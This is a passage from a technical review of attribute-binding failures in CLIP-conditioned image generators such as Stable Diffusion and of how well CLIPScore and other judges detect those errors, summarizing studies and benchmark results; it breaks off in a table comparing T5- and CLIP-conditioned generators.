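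Kamath and colleagues also tested whether CLIP matches captions to images correctly when a decoder can recover the captions from their embeddings. They used 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ by one word. ViT-L/14 failed to match the captions to the right images in 96% of cases where the decoder got either caption wrong, and in 59% of cases where it got both right. They conclude that a recoverable caption is necessary but not sufficient for correct matching. The photographs tested verbs, positions and single adjectives, but not two objects with different colours.

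### Colours that a trained classifier can recover

Koishigarina and colleagues gave the pooled embedding an easier test, using linear classifiers and synthetic scenes of two objects, either simple shapes or animals. Each classifier predicted the colour or other attribute of one kind of object by computing a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for every possible answer and picking the highest. On test scenes with new combinations, the classifiers were right 99% to 100% of the time for text embeddings and 95% to 99% for image embeddings. CLIP itself chose correctly between an image's caption and a version with the attributes swapped only 50% to 56% of the time.

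The paper compares the classifiers with a chance level of 12%, for eight possible colours. This makes the result look stronger than it is, because a classifier could reach 50% by identifying the two colours in the scene and guessing between them. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to register which colours were present without assigning them to objects. A linear classifier still recovered the correct colour from these encoders' text embeddings 85% of the time, probably because the training had not removed word order. CLIP's text embeddings do contain binding information, but their 100% accuracy is more fairly compared with 85% than with 12%.

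The text and image embeddings both record which colour belongs to which object, but in different directions. Classifiers that read this information from text and from images would have similar weights if the directions matched, but the cosine between the two sets of weights was only 0.09 to 0.20. Applying a linear transformation to the text embeddings, learned with swapped captions as wrong answers, raised the cosine to between 0.65 and 0.78. It also raised the accuracy of matching captions to images of simple shapes from 58% to 95%. The gain was smaller on SugarCrepe, a benchmark with photographs and more natural captions, where accuracy on swapped words rose from 62% to 74%. The researchers suggest that CLIP's training gave it no incentive to align the two directions, since the right objects and colours are usually enough to identify a caption.

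The test by Kamath and colleagues was much harder. Their decoder was trained on ordinary web captions and had to write out whole sentences with unusual pairs of nouns, while these classifiers named a single attribute in scenes like those in their training data. A weak signal of the pairing could be enough for a classifier but not for the decoder.

Even a faint record of the pairing conflicts with the simple account that CLIP loses the information. Stable Diffusion 1 receives the end marker's state, which contains anything a classifier can recover from the pooled embedding. Its cross-attention layers first multiply the token states by learned matrices, much like the matrix that improved CLIP's matching, so the image network could in principle have learned to extract the pairing. When it still swaps colours, the pairing may be too faint in ordinary prompts, or the network may not have been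 trained to use it.

### What unCLIP does with a CLIP image embedding

unCLIP, the OpenAI design behind DALL-E 2, first predicts a CLIP image embedding from the caption. A diffusion decoder then produces an image from that embedding, which provides much less information than a full table of token states. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) found that unCLIP was worse at binding attributes to objects than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that has its own text encoder and doesn't use a CLIP embedding. For example, unCLIP struggled more with the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube".

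In a reconstruction test by Ramesh and colleagues, CLIP's image encoder turned an existing picture into an embedding, and the decoder redrew the picture from that embedding. In two of the three examples, the decoder mixed up the colours of two objects, and in the third it didn't reliably reproduce the objects' relative sizes. Because the test starts from a picture, a misread prompt can't explain these errors. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the CLIP embedding doesn't explicitly bind attributes to objects. They had also kept GLIDE's text pathway in the decoder, hoping it would supply the binding, but it helped little.

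This is only indirect evidence about Stable Diffusion, which receives token states from the text encoder and no image embedding. Ramesh and colleagues show samples but do not measure how often either model makes binding errors. Still, the reconstructions are consistent with the classifier results. A classifier can recover colours from CLIP's image embeddings with at least 95% accuracy in simple scenes, yet an image network trained on such embeddings mixed colours up. The two studies used different versions of CLIP, so the comparison is loose.

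### Which token states carry the colour

In Stable Diffusion, the colour could reach the image through the text encoder's states at the colour word, at the object word, or at the end marker and padding. *Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) tried to distinguish these routes. Because of the causal mask, only the states from "sphere" onwards can mix the two colour-object pairs in "a red cube and a blue sphere".

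Zhuang and colleagues first measured how much a colour word changes the state of the noun after it, using 60 familiar objects and 7 colours. The effect varied widely between colours for the same object, especially if the object has a typical colour, as a banana does. They call this attribute bias. The end marker's state varied less, and they suggest that the word states are more erratic because CLIP's training doesn't supervise them directly.

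They then swapped states between pairs of prompts such as "blue apple" and "apple", always leaving the state at the colour word in place, and generated images with Stable Diffusion.

| Case | State at the object comes from | End-marker and padding states come from | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "blue apple" | "blue apple" | Colour present, but unusual combinations often look painted or distorted |
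| 2 | "apple" | "blue apple" | Similar to case 1, sometimes with a weaker colour |
| 3 | "blue apple" | "apple" | Realistic image, often without the colour if the combination is unusual |
| 4 | "apple" | "apple" | Realistic image, colour usually missing |

The colour therefore seems to depend heavily on the end marker and the padding. The state at the object also contributes, since a red cat stayed red in case 3 but not in case 4. The colour word's own state had surprisingly little effect, since a "green car" lost its green in case 4 although the state at "green" was still there.

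Three further cases divided the end marker and its 73 padding positions into three groups of similar size. The image showed the colour when the first group carried it, but in the other two cases green was pale and red disappeared. Later padding states seem to lose part of the information in the end marker's state. Across 19,648 object-attribute combinations, the cosine similarity between the end marker's state and the last padding state was most often about 0.66 or 0.71.

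Zhuang and colleagues found that the padding also mixed objects when a prompt named two of them. In a prompt with a bird and a car, the states at "bird" and "car" drew attention from separate parts of the image, while the padding states drew it from overlapping parts. They blame this for colours that leak from one object to the other. Their evidence is a handful of example images, so it can't show how many binding errors arise this way.

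If the padding states do cause many of the binding errors, the generator and a CLIP judge share less of the fault than their common encoder suggests, because the judge doesn't use those states. It may still miss the resulting errors, but for a different reason.

Magnet, the correction that Zhuang and colleagues propose, changes only the states at the objects:

ĉ = c + α · v⁺ − β · v⁻

For "cube", c is the original state. The vector v⁺ is the change in the state of "cube" when "red" comes before it, and v⁻ is the change when "blue" does. Magnet estimates both from five similar objects, because a single object's state varies too much. It calculates the strengths α and β from how much the padding differs from the end marker.

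The researchers generated ten images for each of 240 prompts that named two coloured objects, and people counted the objects and their colours. Magnet raised the share of requested objects that appeared from 65.8% to 68.6%, and among the objects that appeared, it raised the share with the right colour from 59.1% to 74.0%. Since the image network was the same in both conditions, the difference comes from the text states. In one example, reversing the signs of α and β swapped the colours of the two objects.

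### Better token states for the same image network

In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) searched directly for better token states. They took prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that tests combinations of objects and attributes, and generated 210 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two other systems. They kept the 30 with the highest BLIP-VQA scores, which come from a model that answers questions about whether each object has its attribute.

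For every prompt, they started from CLIP's table of token states and adjusted it until the frozen image network could denoise the chosen images well:

c* = argmin_c E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

Here c is the table, z_t is a compressed image with noise ε added at step t, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise. The procedure reduces the error by changing only c, whereas normal training would change the network's weights. The researchers then generated new images from the optimized table.

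| Category | CLIP's own states | States optimized for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Texture | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Shape | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The colour score doubled with the same image network, so the network can produce many of the right combinations when given suitable input, and much of the fault lies in the token states. A better text encoder might still not raise the score to 0.75, because each optimized table has 59,136 numbers fitted to 30 images of a single prompt, and could store the layout of those images as well as the pairing of colours and objects. The same score was also used to select the images and grade the results, which may have inflated the gain.

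A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Zarei and colleagues trained a single linear projection to correct the token states of all prompts, again with CLIP and the image network frozen. For the token at position i, it takes the state c_i together with s neighbours on either side:

c′_i = Wᵀ[c_{i−s}, …, c_{i+s}] + b

The colour score rose from 0.38 to 0.54, which is about two fifths of the gain from optimizing each prompt separately. The score was 0.48 without the neighbours, and fine-tuning the whole CLIP text encoder gave 0.52. People who compared images for the same prompt preferred the version with the projection in 51.9% of cases and the original in 34.6%, and rated the rest as equal.

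A linear projection can only rearrange what the token states already contain, so its success supports Koishigarina and colleagues' view that CLIP keeps much of the binding information in a form that other components don't use well. But part of the improvement could come from the projection making objects or colours more prominent, so that fewer are missing from the image. BLIP-VQA gives a low score to an image with a missing object as well as to one with swapped colours.

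Zarei and colleagues also looked for the source of the fault in CLIP. At each layer, they measured how much one token contributes to another's state. They multiplied the contributing token's value vectors by the attention weights and the output matrices, summed over the attention heads, and took the length of the resulting vector. In the last layer, for the prompt "a green bench and a red car", "green" contributes more than "red" to the state at "car". The last layer had such a misdirected contribution in 65.7% of the benchmark's colour prompts, compared with an average of 18.7% over all layers.

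When the researchers suppressed the wrong attention connections in CLIP's last three layers and strengthened the right ones, the colour score improved by only 2.93%. They therefore treat misdirected attention as a minor source of error and the poor fit between CLIP's output and the image network as the major one.

### Why the second object fares worse

Only the second object's state can mix both colours, so errors should be more common on that object. In *TIE* (2026), Hong, Choi and colleagues classified each object's colour as right, wrong or missing in 220 images that showed both requested objects. The second object's colour was wrong or missing considerably more often than the first object's.

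Hong and colleagues looked for a property of the token states that could predict such failures, and settled on a measure they call token entropy. For a state c_i with d numbers, it is

H_i = −(1 / log d) · Σ_j p_ij · log p_ij, where p_ij = |c_ij| / Σ_k |c_ik|

The entropy is 0 if only one number in the state is nonzero and 1 if all the numbers have the same size. Words later in the prompt had higher entropy. Comparing the same nouns in early and late positions controls for differences in vocabulary. In the larger of the two encoders studied, the later position added 0.0033 on average, a tiny but very consistent increase. Entropy was also higher for objects and colours that the generator had left out or rendered wrongly.

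States with high entropy tend to point towards the average direction of all CLIP token states, so they may be less distinctive. To test whether this causes failures, Hong and colleagues rotated the states of objects and attributes by a fixed amount. Rotating them towards the average direction raised the share of missing concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%. Random rotations of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but more for missing objects and colours than for swapped ones.

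To study swapped colours, Hong and colleagues examined CLIP's first attention layer. When they hid a colour word from attention in that layer, the share of images without the requested concept rose by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point when they hid it in a middle layer. Hiding function words in the first layer changed the text states 8.4 times as much as hiding the colour word, but raised the share by only 1.5 points. If CLIP connects colours to objects mainly in its first layer, that could explain why Zarei and colleagues gained so little by correcting the last three layers.

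The first layer of the CLIP ViT-L text encoder appears to connect words mostly because they are close together. A randomly chosen correct pair of colour and object had a higher attention score than a randomly chosen incorrect pair 98% of the time, largely because a colour usually comes right before its noun. The figure fell to 63%, where 50% is chance, when the incorrect pairs had the same number of tokens between the words as the correct ones.

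Hong and colleagues' method, also called TIE, first amplifies states with high entropy. It then moves the states of a colour and its object towards each other, more strongly if their first-layer attention is weak, and pushes incorrect pairs apart. On Stable Diffusion XL, the BLIP-VQA score for colour rose from 0.594 to 0.700. The gains on two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 were much smaller, from 0.784 to 0.794 and from 0.777 to 0.783. These newer models already score well without the correction, and the Stable Diffusion 3 design also uses T5, so errors in the CLIP states may matter less to them.

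### Overlapping attention in the image network

The image network can also cause binding errors by itself. If the image region where the cube forms gives most of its cross-attention weight to "blue", the cube will turn blue, even if the text encoder's state at "cube" correctly reflects "red". This overlap between words' attention maps could persist with a better text encoder.

The text encoder returns the same states every time it processes a prompt, so it can't fully explain binding errors. If the generator produces a red cube from one sample of starting noise and a blue cube from another, using the same prompt, the difference must come from the noise and how the image network handles it. Poor token states can make errors more likely, but they don't determine which images have them.

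Some of the strongest evidence that the image network is at fault comes from generators without CLIP text encoders. Zarei and colleagues tested two versions of DeepFloyd, both of which use T5 as their text encoder. The standard version scored 0.604 on colour, but the one with a smaller first-stage network scored only 0.436. PixArt-α, which also uses T5, scored between 0.39 and 0.42 depending on resolution, barely above Stable Diffusion 1.4's 0.38. Applying a linear projection to the text states raised PixArt-α's score at the lower resolution from 0.39 to 0.53, almost as large a gain as for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A mismatch between text states and image network may therefore be common in image generators rather than specific to CLIP.

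Attend-and-Excite corrects the attention maps without changing the text states. It adjusts the noisy image during generation so that every object in the prompt receives attention. In the human evaluation by Zhuang and colleagues, it raised the share of requested objects that appeared from 65.8% to 84.6%, a far larger gain than Magnet's. Of the objects that appeared, 66.2% had the right colour, up from 59.1% originally but below Magnet's 74.0%. Hong and colleagues adapted Attend-and-Excite to Stable Diffusion XL and found no improvement in colour, though it wasn't designed for that model. Correcting the attention maps seems to help more with missing objects than with misplaced colours.

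Overlapping attention maps can result from poor text states, because the image network computes its keys from those states. In one example from Zarei and colleagues, words that had drawn attention from the wrong parts of the image matched the right parts after the linear projection, with no change to the image network. In such cases, the encoder's error reaches the image through the overlap, so the two explanations are compatible. The DeepFloyd comparison is harder to explain this way, since both versions have the same kind of text encoder and differ in the size of an image network. When an error comes from the image network, there is no particular reason to expect a CLIP judge to miss it just because the generator also uses CLIP.

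## What CLIPScore misses when it grades binding

Evaluators need to know how often a CLIP judge misses binding errors regardless of which generator made the image before they attribute a miss to a shared encoder. Photographs and computer-rendered scenes give the cleanest baseline because no text-to-image generator produced them.

### Matching captions to existing images

*SelfEval* (Rambhatla and Misra, 2023) tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on six kinds of caption matching. CLIP received an image with several captions and had to give the correct one the highest similarity. The images came from existing datasets, including annotated photographs and CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes of simple shapes.

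| Task | Chance | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Distance covered from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 50% | 55.4% | 11% |
| Colour | 25% | 85.2% | 80% |
| Counting | 25% | 67.8% | 57% |
| Shape | 33% | 91.1% | 87% |
| Spatial relations | 25% | 40.5% | 21% |
| Word order | 20% | 51.0% | 39% |

The tasks have different numbers of captions, so the last column rescales accuracy to make chance 0% and a perfect score 100%. For colour it is (85.2 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 80%. CLIP recognizes colours and shapes well, but it does little better than guessing at telling which attribute belongs to which object. Rambhatla and Misra describe CLIP as close to chance on everything except colour and shape, which is true of binding but hardly of counting or word order.

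On the binding task, CLIP scored the wrong caption higher for 44.6% of the images. If its error rate is the same on generated images, it will miss about 45% of binding errors when it compares an image with the original and the swapped prompt. CLIP could therefore miss that share of Stable Diffusion's errors even if the two models did not share a text encoder.

Winoground is a harder test. Each item has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order. The text score measures whether a model picks the right caption for each image, and the image score whether it picks the right image for each caption. An item counts as correct only if the model gets both choices right. With image vectors v₀ and v₁ and their matching caption vectors u₀ and u₁, the conditions are:

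Text score: v₀·u₀ > v₀·u₁ and v₁·u₁ > v₁·u₀

Image score: v₀·u₀ > v₁·u₀ and v₁·u₁ > v₀·u₁

Rambhatla and Misra report a text score of 30.25% and an image score of 8.00% for CLIP ViT-L/14. Random guessing would get 25% on either score.

One would expect a score this far below chance from a model that nearly ignores word order. It gives the two captions almost the same vector, so the image that better fits their shared words gets the higher score under both captions. The model is then right for one caption and wrong for the other, so it fails the item. Small, meaningless differences between the caption vectors could still produce a text score near 25%, because there the model compares two captions for the same image.

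The image score is closer to how developers use CLIPScore, because they compare two generators by scoring different images against the same prompt. A larger object or a more typical view can then affect the score more than whether the right object is red.

Winoground doesn't isolate binding. Its captions also swap verbs, positions and other words. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) cites earlier research showing that models fail some items for unrelated reasons, such as small or out-of-focus objects. The paper's measurements suggest that a larger CLIP model helps only a little. ViT-B/32 has a text score of 31.2% and an image score of 11.0%, while ViT-bigG/14, with about 2.5 billion parameters, reaches 35.5% and 15.0%.

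### Scoring generated images

Generated images could be harder for CLIP than photographs, since they often contain distorted objects or unusual combinations. *Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis with Attention Map Control of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether CLIP could recognize colours in images generated from prompts of the form "a blue horse and a purple cake". The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and methods built on it. The test used 100 images picked at random from those in which every human respondent had found both objects in the right colours.

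For each object, CLIP scored the image against eleven phrases that differed only in colour, such as "a blue horse", "a red horse" and "a purple horse". The phrase with the right colour scored highest for only 43% of the 200 objects.

Guessing among eleven colours would give 9%, so CLIP clearly responds to colour. But a judge that recognized both colours in the image, without knowing which object had which, would be right about half the time, and CLIP did slightly worse. Some of its mistakes may have involved similar colours, such as red and pink, or colours that are typical of an object. Since every image was correct, the test shows CLIP often scores a wrong description of a good image above the right one. It doesn't directly measure how often CLIP accepts an image with swapped colours.

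In *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024) improved the binding of several generators and tracked the effect on CLIPScore. Their first method, focused cross-attention, lets an attribute word affect only the parts of the image that attend to its object. Their second, DisCLIP, encodes phrases of the prompt separately and joins the results to the encoding of the full prompt.

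To measure attribute binding, Trusca and colleagues built a judge called EPViT. It starts from CLIP ViT-L/14's image encoder and also takes the names of two objects, which a CLIP text encoder turns into vectors. They trained it on Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, to predict the attributes of the two objects and the relationship between them. If the prompt describes a red cube and a blue sphere, EPViT estimates the probability that the cube is red and the probability that the sphere is blue, then averages their logarithms. It then does the same with the colours swapped. EPViT accuracy is the share of images for which the original pairing gets the higher average.

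The researchers first tested EPViT on real photographs from DAA-200, a set of 200 pairings they assembled from Visual Genome. EPViT scored the right pairing higher in 91% of cases, and CLIPScore did so in 63%. The comparison favours EPViT because it was trained on other photographs from Visual Genome. On generated images, EPViT's scores correlated at 0.51 with people's judgments of whether both objects had the right attribute.

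The table gives the results for CC-500, a set of prompts that name two coloured objects. The first number in each cell is for the original generator and the second is for the version with the new methods. "Leakage" is the share of cases in which people saw at least part of an object in the other object's colour. The CLIP scores come from ViT-L/14, and their size suggests they are CLIPScore values multiplied by 100.

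| Generator | Both objects correct, according to people | Leakage, according to people | EPViT accuracy | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.7% → 22.2% | 64.9% → 56.8% | 61.1% → 66.3% | 82.5 → 82.0 |
| DeepFloyd | 35.6% → 43.1% | 73.0% → 60.6% | 64.4% → 70.4% | 85.3 → 84.7 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 46.8% → 60.2% | 65.4% → 64.5% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 87.1 → 87.1 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 23.4% → 25.6% | 77.5% → 69.7% | 52.4% → 55.6% | 81.2 → 80.8 |
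| SynGen | 45.3% → 47.2% | 32.1% → 27.4% | 87.8% → 88.1% | 87.0 → 87.1 |

People saw an improvement in every row, but the CLIP score never rose by more than 0.1 points and fell for three of the generators. DeepFloyd's scores varied by about 2 points, so its fall of 0.6 means little.

Comparisons among the original generators suggest that CLIPScore rises when an image contains the requested objects but changes little when colours leak onto the wrong one. Attend-and-Excite and SynGen produced both objects correctly about equally often, and their CLIP scores were nearly identical (87.1 and 87.0), although SynGen had half as much leakage. Attend-and-Excite had about the same leakage as Stable Diffusion but produced both objects correctly more than twice as often, and its CLIP score was 4.6 points higher. The generators differ in other ways too, so this evidence is not conclusive.

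The DeepFloyd results matter for the question of shared encoders because DeepFloyd uses T5, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the same text encoder as the judge. Leakage fell by 8.1 points for Stable Diffusion and by 12.4 for DeepFloyd, but the CLIP score didn't reflect the improvement in either case. (The paper's text gives the fall for DeepFloyd as 2.5 points, which doesn't match its table.) We would expect the score to miss both improvements if the judge is weak whichever generator it grades. The shared encoder could still have a smaller additional effect, because average scores are much less sensitive than miss rates on confirmed errors.

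### Agreement with human ratings

T2I-CompBench, the benchmark that Zarei and colleagues used, does not use CLIPScore to grade attribute binding. It has 300 test prompts in each of six categories: colour, shape, texture, spatial relations, non-spatial relations and complex prompts. It grades the first three, which cover binding, with BLIP-VQA, which checks each pairing with a separate question, one about the cube and one about the sphere. It grades spatial relations with an object detector and non-spatial relations, such as one person talking to another, with CLIPScore.

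*T2I-FineEval* (Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well these metrics agree with human ratings of images from six generators. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if a metric and the raters put the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Generator | BLIP-VQA, colour | BLIP-VQA, shape | BLIP-VQA, texture | CLIPScore, non-spatial relations |
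|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Composable Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Structure Diffusion | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| GORS | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

BLIP-VQA scores agree well with human judgments on colour but much less on shape. Hosseini and colleagues follow the benchmark's choice of metrics, so they give no correlation for CLIPScore on binding, and the last column is not a substitute for one. That column does show that CLIPScore is unreliable even on non-spatial relations, the category the benchmark reserves for it. Two other metrics based on questions about the image averaged 0.38 in that category, although a third, TIFA, reached only 0.17.

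All six generators are versions of Stable Diffusion or methods built on it, so they all have CLIP text encoders. Without a generator with a T5 encoder for comparison, the correlations can't show whether a shared encoder makes CLIPScore less accurate. The differences in correlation between generators must partly have other causes, because Composable Diffusion and Structure Diffusion both build on Stable Diffusion 2 here, yet CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.58 for one and −0.12 for the other.

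### Could any pair of vectors represent binding?

CLIP's poor results could come from its training, which better data might fix, or from its design. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the design is the cause. They claim to prove that a model that compares one image vector with one text vector by cosine similarity can't handle basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation all at once.

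Kang and colleagues' proof assumes perfect encoders that can put any image or text in its ideal position, if one exists. It also assumes a simplified world with no more objects than the vectors have dimensions, where each object has one representative image and one text. They reason that if the ideal positions don't exist even under these favorable conditions, they can't exist in the real world.

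They then state what the vectors must do. Write i for an image vector, t for a text vector and x_a for object x with attribute a. Basic content requires an image of x and y to be closer to the text "x" than to the name of an absent object z:

i(x, y)·t(x) > i(x, y)·t(z)

Binding requires, among other things, that two images with the same objects and attributes in different pairings have different vectors:

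i(x_a, y_b)·i(x_b, y_a) < 1

A similar requirement applies to spatial relations when images show the same objects in different places. For negation, the negated version of a text must be less similar to that text than to any other.

The argument against binding begins with the best position for an image of two objects, x₁ and x₂. Kang and colleagues want its vector to be close to the vectors of x₁ and x₂ and far from those of all other objects. This amounts to maximizing

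i(x₁, x₂) · [2i(x₁) + 2i(x₂) − Σⱼ i(xⱼ)]

where the sum runs over all objects. They treat that sum as approximately zero, on the grounds that random vectors point in all directions. The best position is then i(x₁) + i(x₂), scaled to length 1, so the vector of a scene is simply the sum of its objects.

Binding is lost if an image's vector is just the sum of vectors for its attributes and objects. An image of a red cube and a blue sphere would then be encoded as "red" plus "cube" plus "blue" plus "sphere". Swapping the colours would give the same sum, so no text encoder could help a judge tell the two images apart.

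This argument describes CLIP's behaviour quite well, but it has weaknesses as a proof that binding is impossible. The requirement for basic content is only that one similarity be greater than another, which leaves many acceptable positions besides the best one. The proof also needs the vectors to sum to nearly zero, which happens only if the encoder arranges them to cancel out. The sum of M randomly chosen vectors of length 1 has a typical length of √M, which is 10 for 100 objects.

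A small example appears to meet the requirements for both content and binding. Suppose every object, every colour and every pairing of the two has its own direction, and the vector for a red cube is mostly "cube", with some "red" and a little "red cube". If the vectors of the objects in a scene are added, the sum changes when two objects swap colours, and an image of a cube is still closer to "cube" than to anything absent from the image. Ten objects and eight colours require 10 + 8 + 80 = 98 directions, which fit within the 512 dimensions of CLIP ViT-B/32.

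There is also experimental evidence against a strict limit. Koishigarina and colleagues applied a linear transformation to CLIP's text embeddings, which made the model much better at matching captions to images of simple shapes, even though it still compared two vectors by their cosine. The geometry may matter more as the vocabulary grows, since 1,000 objects and 100 attributes have 100,000 possible pairings. Binding would then still be possible, but it would be hard to represent and training could easily fail to produce it.

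The proof is also narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, no two of the four abilities can exist together, but the proofs are meant to show only that basic content rules out each of the other three.

Kang and colleagues propose keeping CLIP but no longer reducing the text and the image to one vector each. They calculate the cosine between every text token and every image patch, and a small neural network turns the resulting table into a score. They report consistent gains over models like CLIP on several benchmarks. For judging Stable Diffusion, however, such a score could increase the overlap between judge and generator, because both would then use the individual token states and not just the state at the end marker.

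### Repairing the judge through its text encoder

Peleg and colleagues still used CLIP's single vector for each image and caption, compared by cosine similarity, but retrained only the text encoder. Their method, CLIC, joins two randomly chosen images side by side and pairs the result with four correct captions and one incorrect caption, made by swapping a word between the descriptions of the two images. If one image shows a red cube and the other a blue sphere, the incorrect caption might describe a blue cube and a red sphere.

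The training combines three losses. The first is CLIP's usual loss. The second compares each correct caption p with the incorrect caption n for the same image v:

−log [ e^(v·p) / (e^(v·p) + e^(v·n)) ]

This loss shrinks as the correct caption's similarity rises above the incorrect one's. The third loss pulls together the vectors of two correct captions that have the same sentences in a different order, so that the encoder doesn't treat every change of order as a change of meaning. Every other training step uses single images and only the usual loss, which helps preserve CLIP's other abilities.

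Peleg and colleagues tested the result on SugarCrepe, which Koishigarina and colleagues had also used, and on SugarCrepe++, a stricter version that adds a second correct caption with different wording, such as "the cat is being chased by a dog" for "the dog is chasing a cat". A model succeeds only if it places the image closer to both correct captions than to the incorrect one. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table shows results for ViT-B/32 after training on about 850,000 images from the RedCaps collection.

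| Test | Original CLIP | With CLIC |
|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62.7% | 72.6% |
| SugarCrepe++, swapped words | 45.7% | 61.5% |
| Winoground, text score | 31.2% | 32.2% |
| Winoground, image score | 11.0% | 12.2% |

The gain of nearly 16 points on SugarCrepe++ came entirely from new text vectors. The frozen image encoder's output must therefore already have contained much of the information needed to choose the right caption, but CLIP's original text vectors did not use it. Peleg and colleagues also report that training the text encoder alone worked better than training the whole model. ViT-L/14 improved from 44.7% to 55.2% with the same training images, and to 59.8% with images from LAION.

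The original text encoder might have been at fault because it confused the captions with each other, or because it separated them in a direction that doesn't match the image vectors. A test in SugarCrepe++ helps distinguish these explanations by leaving out the image and checking whether the two correct captions are closer to each other than to the incorrect one. On swapped words, the RedCaps version of CLIC scored 23.1%, slightly worse than the original CLIP's 25.9%, even though it was much better at matching captions to images. The version trained on COCO photographs had the highest text-only score of the four CLIC versions, 47.2%, but the lowest score for matching images, 52.9%.

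A model's ability to tell captions apart is thus partly independent of its ability to match them to images. This supports Koishigarina and colleagues' view that the main problem is poor alignment between text and image vectors. That problem would make CLIPScore less reliable on every generator's images, including those from generators that use T5.

Training on incorrect captions can also make a judge less reliable. DAC-LLM, an earlier method that Peleg and colleagues tested, raised the score for swapped words on SugarCrepe from 62.7% to 74.6% but lowered it on SugarCrepe++ from 45.7% to 32.2%. The model had apparently learned to detect changes in wording, but not whether they changed the meaning. Used as a judge, it might give a correct image a low score because the prompt was phrased in an unfamiliar way.

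CLIC could also help evaluators test for a correlated blind spot. A ViT-L/14 judge retrained with CLIC keeps its original image encoder, but its text weights no longer match those of Stable Diffusion 1. If retraining reduced the miss rate more for Stable Diffusion's errors than for equally difficult errors from a generator that uses T5, the shared text encoder would be a likely reason. The benchmarks in the table consist of photographs, so they don't settle this.

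Retraining the text encoder barely improved the choice between images. Winoground's image score rose by only 1.2 points, or about five of its 400 items, which could be chance. Even Peleg and colleagues' strongest CLIP model reached only 17.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Some of these failures probably come from the image encoder, which may fail to detect a small object or may give two visibly different pictures nearly the same vector, as *Eyes Wide Shut?* found. The text encoder could also contribute, because the image score stays low as long as two captions with the same words have similar vectors. EPViT's 91% on real photographs suggests that training the image encoder on attributes can fix part of the problem. However, EPViT also receives the names of the objects and compares them one pair at a time, so better image vectors alone can't explain its success.

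## Generators conditioned on T5, as humans and CLIPScore rank them

A judge that misses the typical errors of CLIP-conditioned generators would also not score a generator higher for avoiding them. If T5 supplies better information about the prompt than CLIP, people should prefer the images from a T5-conditioned generator, while a CLIP judge might score the two generators equally. Google's results with Imagen seem at first to fit this pattern, but a more direct comparison by researchers at Meta does not.

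### Imagen with T5 and with CLIP

Saharia and colleagues trained versions of Imagen's image network with different text encoders: two sizes of BERT (an older language model), five sizes of T5, and the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. Each image network had 300 million parameters and produced images of 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers generated images for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, using guidance weights from 1 to 10. At each weight they computed the CLIP score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely the generated images as a group resemble real photographs. T5-XXL, the largest T5, scored about the same as CLIP on both.

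They also wrote DrawBench, a harder set of about 200 prompts in 11 categories. The colour category includes "A black apple and a green backpack", and other categories test counting, positions, misspelled words and written text. The small models did badly on these prompts, so the researchers trained billion-parameter models, again using either T5-XXL or CLIP. In each category, 25 raters compared sets of eight images and chose the set that better represented the prompt, or said they were indifferent. They preferred the T5-XXL images in all 11 categories.

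The CLIP scores and human ratings are for different images, made from different prompts by models of different sizes, so they don't show that the CLIP score missed an advantage that people could see. Saharia and colleagues report no CLIP scores for the DrawBench comparison and no human comparison of the two encoders on MS-COCO. People might have rated the encoders equally on MS-COCO too, because it leaves little room for improvement. When raters judged whether captions accurately described images, the finished Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100 and the real photographs 91.9.

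The tie on FID also weakens the case that the judge is biased. FID doesn't use the prompt, so a text encoder shared with the judge can't affect it. For the same reason, FID can't measure whether an image matches its prompt, such as whether the right object is red.

T5-XXL is also much larger than CLIP's text encoder, with 4.6 billion parameters. Saharia and colleagues found that larger versions of T5 gave better results on both scores, and that only the largest matched CLIP on MS-COCO. The raters' preference on DrawBench may therefore come from T5-XXL's size, its training on text alone, or both.

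### People and CLIPScore on the same tasks

Rambhatla and Misra report both human votes and CLIPScores for two pairs of generators. One is a pair of pixel models, which denoise the image directly, and the other is a pair of latent models, which denoise a compressed grid, as Stable Diffusion does.

| Pair | Generator with CLIP | Generator with T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | CLIP ViT-L/14, DALL-E 2 architecture, 4.2 billion parameters | Similar to Imagen, 7.5 billion parameters |
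| Latent | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, publicly available weights | Similar to Stable Diffusion, 5.8 billion parameters |

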